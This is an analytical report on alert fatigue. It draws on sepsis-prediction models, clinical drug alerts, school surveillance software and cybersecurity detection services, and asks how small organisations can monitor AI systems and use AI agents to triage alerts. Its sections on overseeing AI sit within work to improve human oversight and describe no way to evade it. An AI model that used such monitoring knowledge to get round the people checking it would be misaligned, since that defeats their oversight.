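The sensitive setting is better only if the staff can check at least about 40 alarms a week. A vendor that ships every customer the same default can't know which of them have that much time, and the default may well be too sensitive for a small site. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 review, notes that designers often favour sensitivity at the expense of specificity, because ignoring a real danger can have serious consequences.

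A monitor that ranks its alarms from most to least suspicious would solve much of this problem. The reviewer could check the top 20 and find at least as many errors as with the strict setting. Ranking works for a weekly review of notes, but not for a sepsis warning, which a nurse has to deal with when it arrives.

A more accurate AI system also makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If only 2 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the sensitive setting still raises about 52 alarms a week, and fewer than 2 of them point to a real error. The reviewer has almost as many alarms to check as before but finds far fewer errors.

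### Why people override alerts

The table assumes that the reviewer checks the twentieth alarm as carefully as the first, but experience with clinical alerts suggests otherwise. Most of that experience concerns warnings about patients, not about faulty AI systems. For instance, when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the record system shows a warning that the doctor can override. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, published in December 2025, repeats that range and gives a median of 87% for drug interactions.

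Doctors who override an alert may already know about a drug interaction and be monitoring the patient for it, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless or tired. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out that clinicians who habitually dismiss false alerts can overlook a true one.

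*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined what makes people stop responding to alerts. It covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics for underserved patients in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received about 1,000 drug warnings a year and accepted almost none.

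In an observational study, clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the study's median, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. However, clinicians who got more reminders may also have differed in other ways that affected acceptance.

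Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders generally did not decline over time. But repetition seemed to matter a great deal. Once a clinician had overridden a drug warning for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so they would probably have missed a change that made the warning important. These findings are fairly good news for small clinics, which can remove a repetitive alert more easily than they can hire another nurse.

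Nurses face similar problems with devices that continuously track patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from such devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 and positive in 14. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and sometimes switched them off.

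### The Epic Sepsis Model

University of Michigan researchers, who gave Epic's sepsis model a score of 0.63, also measured how many alarms it would produce. They looked at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. With the alarm set at a score of 6 out of 100, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff would therefore have to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at the first alert for each patient.

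Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases that the model did flag. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 183 had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time, so the alert might have helped one in 38.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a hypothetical setting. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It said each health system had to set thresholds "for each type of user". Epic is right that the best threshold depends on who responds. But a threshold of 6 was within the company's recommended range, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the hospital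 used it. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of septic patients missed at 6.

The disagreement over accuracy came mostly from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by flagging cases doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded the model's scores from after a doctor had intervened.

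Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. Michigan could examine it because it had researchers, a large set of patient records and a committee for clinical AI, which Singh led. Nurses at a small hospital might have noticed the false warnings, but probably not the missed cases.

Epic released a second, better version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems, and it beat the first version at every site. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the measure on which the first version had scored 0.63 at Michigan. But as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

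Two other studies tested the second version without showing the alerts to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. Of the three teams, only Tuttle's tested the product without first adjusting it to local patients, and it used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for an initial evaluation.

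| Study | Version of the model | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | First | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, adjusted to each site | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, adjusted to the health system | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not adjusted | 62% | 14.5% |

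The second version finds many more of the septic patients, but most of its alarms are still false. The share that are correct depends partly on how sepsis is defined. The 11% in the Dutta study is based on the definition used to train the model. Under two other standard definitions, the shares were 7% and 6%.

The four health systems in the Wong study also show that a single default threshold could fit some hospitals badly. To flag 60% of septic patients, one system would have to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. At a threshold of 25, the first would miss more cases than it intended, and the second would get more alarms. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but a small hospital that kept the default would have no way of knowing which of these problems it had.

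### What this means for a very small hospital

The Dutta study is unusually relevant to small sites because Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals. The model ranked patients about as well there as at the academic hospitals, scoring 0.89 and 0.88 respectively. However, only 0.9% of visits to the critical access hospitals involved sepsis, compared with 3.9% at the academic ones. The critical access hospitals scored 0.12 and the academic hospitals 0.25 on a measure that summarises how often alarms are right across all possible thresholds.

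Across the whole health system, the balanced threshold flagged 82% of septic patients and 19% of the others. If those rates held at a critical access hospital, 1,000 visits would produce about 7 correct alarms and 191 false ones, because so few patients would have sepsis. Fewer than 4% of the alarms would be right. The true share is probably higher, because healthier patients tend to get lower scores and trigger fewer alarms. The hospital could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more cases.

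Adjusting the model to local patients is also harder for a small hospital. Mass General Brigham trained it on about 250,000 visits. The two critical access hospitals had about 1,000 visits a month each, so either would need about 20 years to collect that many alone. They got an adjusted model because they belong to a large system. An independent hospital might manage with less data, or use the unadjusted product, which did reasonably well in the Tuttle study.

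The figures so far count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues also looked at the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed each high score within eight hours. It did for only about 4% of them, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This figure is more realistic for a nurse who has to answer each alert.

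A hospital can reduce alarms by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model's hour-by-hour score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. The simulation may overstate the danger, since a nurse who has seen the first alert may already be watching the patient. Even so, a hospital should check which alerts would be muted before relying on this method.

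### Alerts that staff do answer

Staff can respond to most alarms even when many are wrong. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also predicts sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with TREWS, describes two years of data from three community and two academic hospitals. The system flagged 82% of septic patients and produced 31,591 alerts, or about nine a day at each hospital. Clinicians entered an assessment of 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they assessed.

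The alarm burden is lower partly because the developers listened to clinicians and made the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting. The 38% figure may be somewhat too high, because a clinician who has just seen a sepsis alert may be more inclined to diagnose sepsis.

A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues compared septic patients by how quickly a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert. Patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital and had less organ failure and shorter stays. Bayesian Health, which sells the system, puts the reduction in deaths at 18%, according to Healthcare Dive.

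The study was observational, so the quick response may not have caused the better outcomes. Clinicians might confirm an alert sooner when a patient has typical symptoms that are easier to treat. A ward with enough nurses will probably answer alerts faster and also give better care overall. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study can't show how many would have died without TREWS. If the benefit is real, it depends on someone being free to respond within three hours, and a small hospital may not have anyone free at night.

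Broader evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies that measured deaths and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. A before-and-after study linked the first version of Epic's model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues are rightly cautious about that result. It relied on billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved.

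Cleveland Clinic (2025) gives the most impressive figures for reducing false alarms without missing more patients. It reported that Bayesian Health's system had cut false alerts tenfold while identifying 46% more cases. These figures come from an announcement, and Cleveland Clinic has invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*. Cleveland Clinic also has 23 hospitals and a dedicated sepsis emergency team at its main campus. The FDA cleared the product in April 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), so a small hospital can now buy something similar, but the purchase wouldn't include an emergency team.

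### The work of reducing alarms

Hospitals have substantially reduced other kinds of alerts, though usually with a lot of expert help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules, which cut alerts by 75%. This required people who could judge whether thousands of alerts had been important and others who could rewrite the rules.

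Removing irrelevant alerts doesn't always change behaviour much. Ancker and colleagues report that after one hospital retired some of its drug interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%. At other hospitals, nurses who specialise in informatics have identified alerts to retire or redesign.

The hours this takes are hard to estimate, but the clinics in the Ancker study give some idea of the scale. They used 3,213 different drug alerts over three and a half years. If a pharmacist took ten minutes to decide whether to keep each one, the review would take about 535 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. A small hospital could avoid most of that work by starting with the ten alerts its staff override most often, but it would still need someone who can judge whether an alert is useless or staff simply dislike it.

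That judgement is hard because physicians disagree about which alerts are safe to remove. Software might help. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes a machine learning system that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. That accuracy is less impressive where doctors override 90% of alerts, because a program that always predicts an override would be right 90% of the time. A filter trained on overrides also learns the doctors' mistakes, so it could hide warnings that they wrongly dismiss.

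*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, looked at three proposed ways to handle alerts: ranking them by severity, making doctors justify overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress the rest. Single-site studies had shown that each was feasible, but not that a small hospital could safely adopt them. It is also easier to count the alerts removed than to find out whether a patient was harmed because one was missing.

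### False alarms in schools

Schools have the same problem with software that scans what students write. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, uses AI to look for signs that students may hurt themselves or others. It sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about six per school day. District officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework, according to the Associated Press analysis *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

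About a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention, a better rate than most of the sepsis studies found. School officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a district might reasonably accept many false alarms in return. But a false alarm can do much more harm in a school than on a ward, where it usually means an unnecessary check. Gaggle flagged a photography class for suspected nudity, and the students were called to the principal's office. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after the software picked up an offensive joke. She was strip-searched and spent a night in a cell. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which leaves little time to consider the context.

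Lawrence later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. It could do so because its staff had reviewed the alerts and kept records. Lurye reports that companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so a school can't compare the rates of different products before buying one. It can learn a product's rate only by tracking the alerts after it buys.

The district let its Gaggle contract end in summer 2025 and moved to a cheaper product, ManagedMethods. The Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the superintendent said the change would save about $35,000 that year but didn't answer a question about how the two products compared. Staff will have to start counting again to learn how often the new software is wrong, because their records of more than 1,200 alerts cover only Gaggle.

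## What cybersecurity shows about tools with and without analysts

Cybersecurity is the nearest thing to a real test of whether monitoring software works when nobody reads its alerts. For years, small firms have bought attack-detection software without hiring anyone to read the alerts, while other firms have bought the same software and paid an outside company to monitor it. Insurers cover both kinds of firm and usually learn of successful attacks through claims. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI faults at small hospitals.

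A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Large organisations often run their own. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on computers and servers that looks for signs of an attack, such as a program that starts encrypting files, and can block the attack. Managed detection and response (MDR) is a paid service in which firms share a provider's SOC, whose analysts act on alerts as well as investigating them.

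### An attack at 2:10 in the morning

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), a yearly analysis of insurance claims, gives a good example of the difference. At-Bay is an American company that sells both cyber insurance and MDR. At 2:10 one morning, attackers used stolen passwords to enter a firm's network through its VPN, the system that lets staff connect from outside the office. The attackers, who belonged to Akira, a group that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom to unlock them, began to probe 126 machines with automated tools. At-Bay's analysts noticed the probing within ten minutes and shut off the stolen login within 15, before the attackers got into any of the machines.

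Suppose the same firm had only EDR, and the software detected the probing just as quickly. If the firm had set it only to send alerts, nobody would read them until staff arrived at eight, almost six hours later. Many of the Akira attacks that At-Bay saw took only hours or minutes from break-in to encryption.

If the firm had turned on automatic blocking, the software could quarantine a malicious program within seconds, which might save the files. But the stolen password would still work, so the attackers could come back and try something the software didn't recognise. Someone would still have to find and close the route the attackers used, though that person might now have until morning.

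### At-Bay's claims data

At-Bay's analysis covers more than 100,000 policy years, where one policy year is one firm insured for one year. Akira caused more than 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025. Of its victims, 60% had a leading EDR product, but the only victims that avoided full encryption also had an MDR service watching that product around the clock. Two-thirds of the attacks happened at night or on a weekend. At-Bay attributes the difference in outcomes to human experts watching the network at all hours.

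The 60% figure is weak evidence against software alone, because At-Bay doesn't report what share of all its customers had EDR. In an invented example, 1,000 firms have the equipment that Akira targets, and 50 become victims, 30 of them (60%) with EDR. If 600 of the 1,000 firms have EDR, 5% of firms become victims whether they have it or not, and the software appears useless. If 800 have it, the rate is under 4% with EDR and 10% without, and the software appears very useful. Firms whose software blocked the attack early may also never have filed a claim, so they wouldn't be counted among the victims.

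The finding about victims that avoided full encryption has a similar weakness. At-Bay doesn't say how many there were, or how many of the fully encrypted victims had MDR. If there were only three, and half of all victims had MDR, there would be a one in eight chance that all three had MDR even if it made no difference.

At-Bay also reports that none of its own MDR customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. This would be strong evidence if the service had thousands of customers. But if 1% of similar firms filed such a claim, a group of 100 customers would have a 37% chance of filing none by luck. The company also advertises a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" for the service, without explaining what this is a percentage of.

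Firms that pay for MDR probably differ from other firms in ways that also protect them. They may install updates faster, or have replaced the VPN equipment that Akira was exploiting. At-Bay notes that smaller companies are less likely to have specialists who maintain the tools they buy, so some of the apparent benefit of MDR could come from better-maintained tools.

Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, gave a more moderate view in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. He said there was "no close substitute" for MDR, but that firms could get "almost the same level of protection" from an effective EDR tool if they set it to block attacks and watched its alerts closely. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second deserves more weight because it goes against his employer's interest in selling MDR. Tyra said many companies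 leave automatic blocking off because they aren't comfortable with it. A small firm could turn it on immediately at no extra cost, but it would struggle to watch alerts closely at weekends.

### Coalition and Sophos

Coalition, another company that sells both cyber insurance and MDR, found that businesses with MDR responded to incidents in half the time of those without it. Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies* gives this as the median response time, but Coalition's own announcement gives it as the mean. The difference matters because a few very slow responses can double a mean without affecting the median. Neither account gives the number of firms or explains how similar the two groups were. A faster response also helps only if it reduces the damage.

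Coalition's prices are more persuasive than its statistic, because an insurer that gives discounts to firms that are no safer will lose money on them. Coalition offers up to 12.5% off the premium to firms with certain MDR services, and one of its executives told Dark Reading that unmanaged EDR doesn't earn the discount. However, Coalition can earn back some of any losses on the discount by selling the MDR.

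Coalition has since changed its argument. In November 2025 it bought Wirespeed, whose software judges alerts automatically, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Acquires MDR Provider Wirespeed* (2025). Coalition's more recent marketing warns of a "human bottleneck" in MDR. Both arguments could be right, since having people review alerts may be better than leaving them unread but slower than using good software. But Coalition made each argument when it had a matching product to sell.

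The security company Sophos, which also sells MDR, commissioned the most detailed of these studies. The survey firm Vanson Bourne asked organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees about their insurance claims after cyberattacks. Sophos' *Quantifying ROI* (2025) reports that claims were 97.5% lower with MDR than with basic endpoint protection, an older and simpler kind of security software. Claims were 85% lower with MDR than with EDR, which is the more relevant comparison here. The figures in the table come from Adam's *ROI の定量化*, the Japanese version of the article. Its middle group also includes users of XDR, a version of EDR that covers more than computers and servers.

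| | Basic protection only | EDR or XDR | MDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations | 63 | 109 | 60 |
| Median claim | $3 million | $500,000 | $75,000 |
| Fully recovered within a week | 18% | 27% | 47% |

Claims varied most among the organisations with EDR. Adam attributes this to how well they could use the tool. Some stopped attacks quickly, while others lacked the skills or couldn't cover nights and weekends. In a statistical model of recovery from a major ransomware attack, EDR users took 55 days, while organisations with only basic protection took 40. Adam suggests that some EDR users tried to handle the attack themselves and called for help too late. If so, a small organisation can be worse off with a tool that makes it feel able to cope alone. But this is speculation, and it doesn't fit well with the table, where EDR users made smaller claims and more of them recovered within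 a week.

The analysis adjusted for industry, size, type of insurance and general level of security, which is more than At-Bay's or Coalition's published figures did. Its main weakness is that it includes only organisations that made a claim. Suppose two groups of firms each suffer three attacks that cost $1 million. The second group has MDR, whose analysts also find four small break-ins that cost $50,000 each to clean up. The median claim is $1 million in the first group and $50,000 in the second, although MDR hasn't made any of the large attacks cheaper. But the study also leaves out every attack that EDR or MDR stopped before it caused a loss, so it could understate the value of either.

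### More independent evidence

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) has less of a conflict of interest, because Marsh is mainly an insurance broker. Marsh compares firms' answers to a security questionnaire with whether they later had a breach. TechIntelPro reports that, of 12 security measures, EDR had the strongest link with fewer breaches, followed by logging and monitoring. Each 25% increase in the share of devices with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Insurance Portal reports that EDR seemed to work best when firms installed it on most of their devices, and that Marsh stressed proper configuration.

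EDR seems to help, even though many of the firms in Marsh's data probably have no one watching it at night. In an earlier Marsh analysis, reported by InsuranceNewsNet (2023), EDR was linked to fewer incidents about as strongly as running a SOC or paying for outside monitoring. The link was much stronger for automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems. Firms that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. But because Marsh ranks each measure separately, its figures don't show how much analysts add at a firm that already has EDR.

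Academic research also favours prevention. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour reviewed studies of which security measures work. The most effective was reducing the number of systems attackers can reach from the internet, followed by installing updates promptly. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, though neither measure is a reason to buy MDR. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined incidents in detail to test the British scheme of basic security measures. The measures worked against many attacks, but the researchers thought firms also needed logging, monitoring and measures against human error.

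Trend Micro sells MDR, yet its *Proactive Security* describes only "a general trend" towards fewer incidents among MDR users. The organisations with the least damage used MDR and also had few weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

An insurer could run a trial to settle how much analysts help. It could take 2,000 small firms that already have EDR, turn on automatic blocking for all of them, give half of them free MDR, and compare the two groups' losses after two years. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to think that analysts help, especially with attacks at night, but the large estimates of their benefit all come from companies that sell the service.

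### What the analysts have to deal with

Paying people to watch alerts doesn't guarantee that they will act on them. In 2013, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target spotted the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details, but the company's security operations centre in Minneapolis ignored the alarm. Target's security staff had also switched off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically.

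Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) introduce *99% False Positives*, their study of why analysts distrust alarms, with this story. They surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. One lead analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them.

In most of these alarms, the software had correctly found what it was looking for, but there was an innocent reason for it. Another interviewee called these "benign triggers". One customer sold a product called a drop table, probably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off without missing real attacks of that kind.

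An analyst has to know the customer's business to recognise a benign trigger, and that knowledge is harder to get from outside. Five of the seven SOCs worked for outside customers, and their analysts saw only the records that each customer chose to share. One said his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down. Others said that analysts passed on anything suspicious because they were afraid of fines or of looking incompetent, which left customers to sort the alarms themselves. A small firm that buys monitoring on these terms may get little more than another set of alarms to sort. It should check that the contract allows the analysts to act.

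Being on site isn't always enough either. One SOC investigated a flood of strange network traffic that the network team at the next desks couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling them.

Attacks are also far rarer than sepsis, which makes the problem of false alarms worse. In one large security operations centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). At that rate, even a filter that correctly judged 99% of real alerts and 99% of false ones would pass on about 100 false alerts for every real one.

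SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts. Nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. The paper calculates that an organisation that gets 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs 94 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The calculation is correct, but sensible teams don't spend the same amount of time on every alert. The paper was sponsored by TandemTrace, whose AI platform it uses as its example.

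Security operations centres (SOCs) are turning to AI, though often informally. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) received 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring. Of these, 79% used AI tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without an agreed way to check the results. These are professional teams, so a small firm's lone IT technician is unlikely to be more systematic.

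Crowley also asked what prompts a SOC to respond. Alerts from security software on computers were the most common trigger, at 86%, but 77% of teams also responded to reports from ordinary users. Even organisations with full-time analysts and expensive tools depend on employees to report something odd when they notice it.

### How a reviewer can make detection worse

Analysts also make mistakes with the alerts they do investigate. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of a working SOC on real alarms from their own systems. They correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct reason. With only 12 people, the true rate could be quite different. Analysts who are right for the wrong reasons may do worse when an attack looks unfamiliar.

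*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates the effects of such mistakes. Three layers of software together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews some of the alerts, and the software acts on the rest, for example by blocking a program. The analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms.

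If p is the share of alerts that the analyst reviews, the system acts on this share of attacks:

0.984 × (0.90p + 1 − p)

For harmless events, the formula is the same with 0.143 in place of 0.984 and 0.05 in place of 0.90. As the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885. Detection falls because the analyst sees only what the software has flagged, so they can mistakenly dismiss a real attack but can't catch one the software missed.

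The table applies these rates to 10,000 events, including 200 attacks, the same proportion as in the simulation. The last column was added for this report and assumes the software doesn't block anything, so nobody acts on an alert unless the analyst confirms it.

| Alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Attacks acted on if the software never blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
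| 12% | 194 | 1,235 | 21 |
| 25% | 192 | 1,068 | 44 |
| 100% | 177 | 69 | 177 |

With blocking on, moving from 12% to full review means missing 17 more attacks but avoiding about 1,170 needless interruptions. Full review is therefore worth it only if a missed attack does less harm than about 70 interruptions. At-Bay puts the average ransomware loss at $422,000 for firms with under $25 million in revenue. If every missed attack cost that much, an interruption would have to cost more than about $6,000 for full review to pay off, even without counting the analyst's wages. Most attacks cost far less, so the real threshold is lower, but this suggests that many small firms are too reluctant to let their software block suspicious activity.

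With blocking off, the result reverses, and the worst arrangement is an alert-only tool that nobody watches. A firm that reviews 12% of its alerts acts on only 21 of the 200 attacks, and every extra hour of review helps.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is somewhere between none and all. Their formulas don't really support this if the software's settings stay the same. On average, each additional alert reviewed removes as many false alarms and loses as many attacks as the one before, so if reviewing the first alert is worthwhile, so is reviewing the last. In the simulation, the analyst picks alerts at random. The conclusion makes more sense if the software acts on the clearest cases and a person reviews the doubtful ones, which could reduce both kinds of error. The numbers are also only illustrative, because Aljumaily and colleagues chose them without calibrating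 them to a real SOC.

### What carries over to AI oversight

A small hospital that buys software to monitor its AI should decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off and nobody is free to respond. In cybersecurity, software can often block a program or cut off one computer with little harm, and staff can undo it in the morning. For a sepsis model, the equivalent might be switching it off automatically when its warnings stop making sense. This is safe only if the ward has another way to catch sepsis and the software alerts the nurses that the model is off.

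Constant monitoring matters less for most AI systems than for cybersecurity. MDR is valuable largely because an attacker can do enormous damage overnight, while a model whose accuracy is slowly declining does harm over weeks or months. A remote analyst who checked each hospital's figures weekly could probably catch most of what a round-the-clock team would, at a fraction of the cost. The exception is an AI agent that can send payments or delete records by itself, because it can do harm as quickly as an attacker.

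Pooling is likely to work less well for AI than for security, where attackers reuse their methods. In 86% of Akira's attacks, the victim had equipment from one manufacturer, SonicWall. When At-Bay's analysts find a new trick in one customer's email, they write a rule that protects thousands of others. But many of the documented faults in clinical alerts were local, like the changed drug code in Boston, so a remote team learns little from them about the next site. These faults, like benign triggers, are also hard to recognise from outside.

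Security analysts also get better feedback. When ransomware encrypts a firm's files, the firm finds a ransom note, and its MDR provider soon learns that it missed the attack. When a sepsis model misses a patient, staff may treat the infection later or attribute the patient's death to another cause, and the monitoring service may never hear about it. A company monitoring AI systems for forty small hospitals would have to find its own mistakes, for example by paying clinicians to review a sample of patient charts at each hospital.

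## Whether AI agents can supply the missing expertise

Most monitoring software raises an alert and leaves a person to find out what happened. AI agents, which are language models that can use other software and decide what to do next, can take on some of that work. An agent can search logs, look up recent changes, suggest a likely cause and recommend a response. Small organisations often have nobody to do these things, so agents make a much stronger case for relying on tools.

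Agents are also becoming easy to get. After a competition for agents that investigate computer break-ins, the SANS Institute installed the top five entries on its free workstation for security investigators. To use one, an organisation only has to add an access key for its chosen language model.

### How an AI reviewer investigates an alert

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the alert, chooses what to look up, uses a tool to find it, and reads the result. It then either looks up something else or writes its report. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026) notes that many AI security tools only summarise an alert or offer a single set of observations, while an investigation usually takes more.

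Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, built an agent for a university's SOC. It runs on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that organisations can install on their own computers, so no data leaves the university. In one real case, an alert warned that a computer on the network had contacted a server that attackers use to control infected machines. The agent took six steps:

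1. It found the network records of the connection.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the server's domain name.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the computer's internal address.
4. It used that address to identify the device.
5. It found the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report with the evidence attached, concluded that the computer was probably infected, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

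Some systems divide this work among several agents and give a more detailed verdict. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent identifies what kind of problem the alert might indicate, others collect the relevant evidence, and another reaches a verdict. The verdict either calls for action or puts the alert in one of four other groups: suspicious but expected behaviour, a faulty rule, faulty data, or too little evidence to tell. If any evidence agent classes the alert as needing action, the system escalates it to a person.

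A similar agent could investigate a clinical AI system. Suppose the share of a sepsis model's warnings that are correct has dropped sharply. The agent could compare blood results from before and after the drop, notice that every creatinine value jumped on the same day, and trace this to a software update that changed the units. If the cause was instead that nurses had started giving antibiotics sooner, the agent might see that in the medication times. But it would need access to these records, and it couldn't find a cause that nobody had recorded, such as the edit that stopped the lead-test alert in Boston.

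### How many real problems agents miss

Wei and colleagues tested their system on investigations from working security operations centres. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Its F1 score on alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. F1 combines the share of real problems a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right, so it doesn't show how many problems the system missed. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

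Other studies do count missed attacks, with very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 judged 98 correctly but missed two attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 correctly and missed none.

The same models did worse on longer investigations, which had about nine questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in each investigation correctly on average, but got everything right in only eight of 25. One early mistake often caused others, for example when a model failed to extract a malicious file and then couldn't answer questions about it. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully solved only four of the 25, so progress had already been fast.

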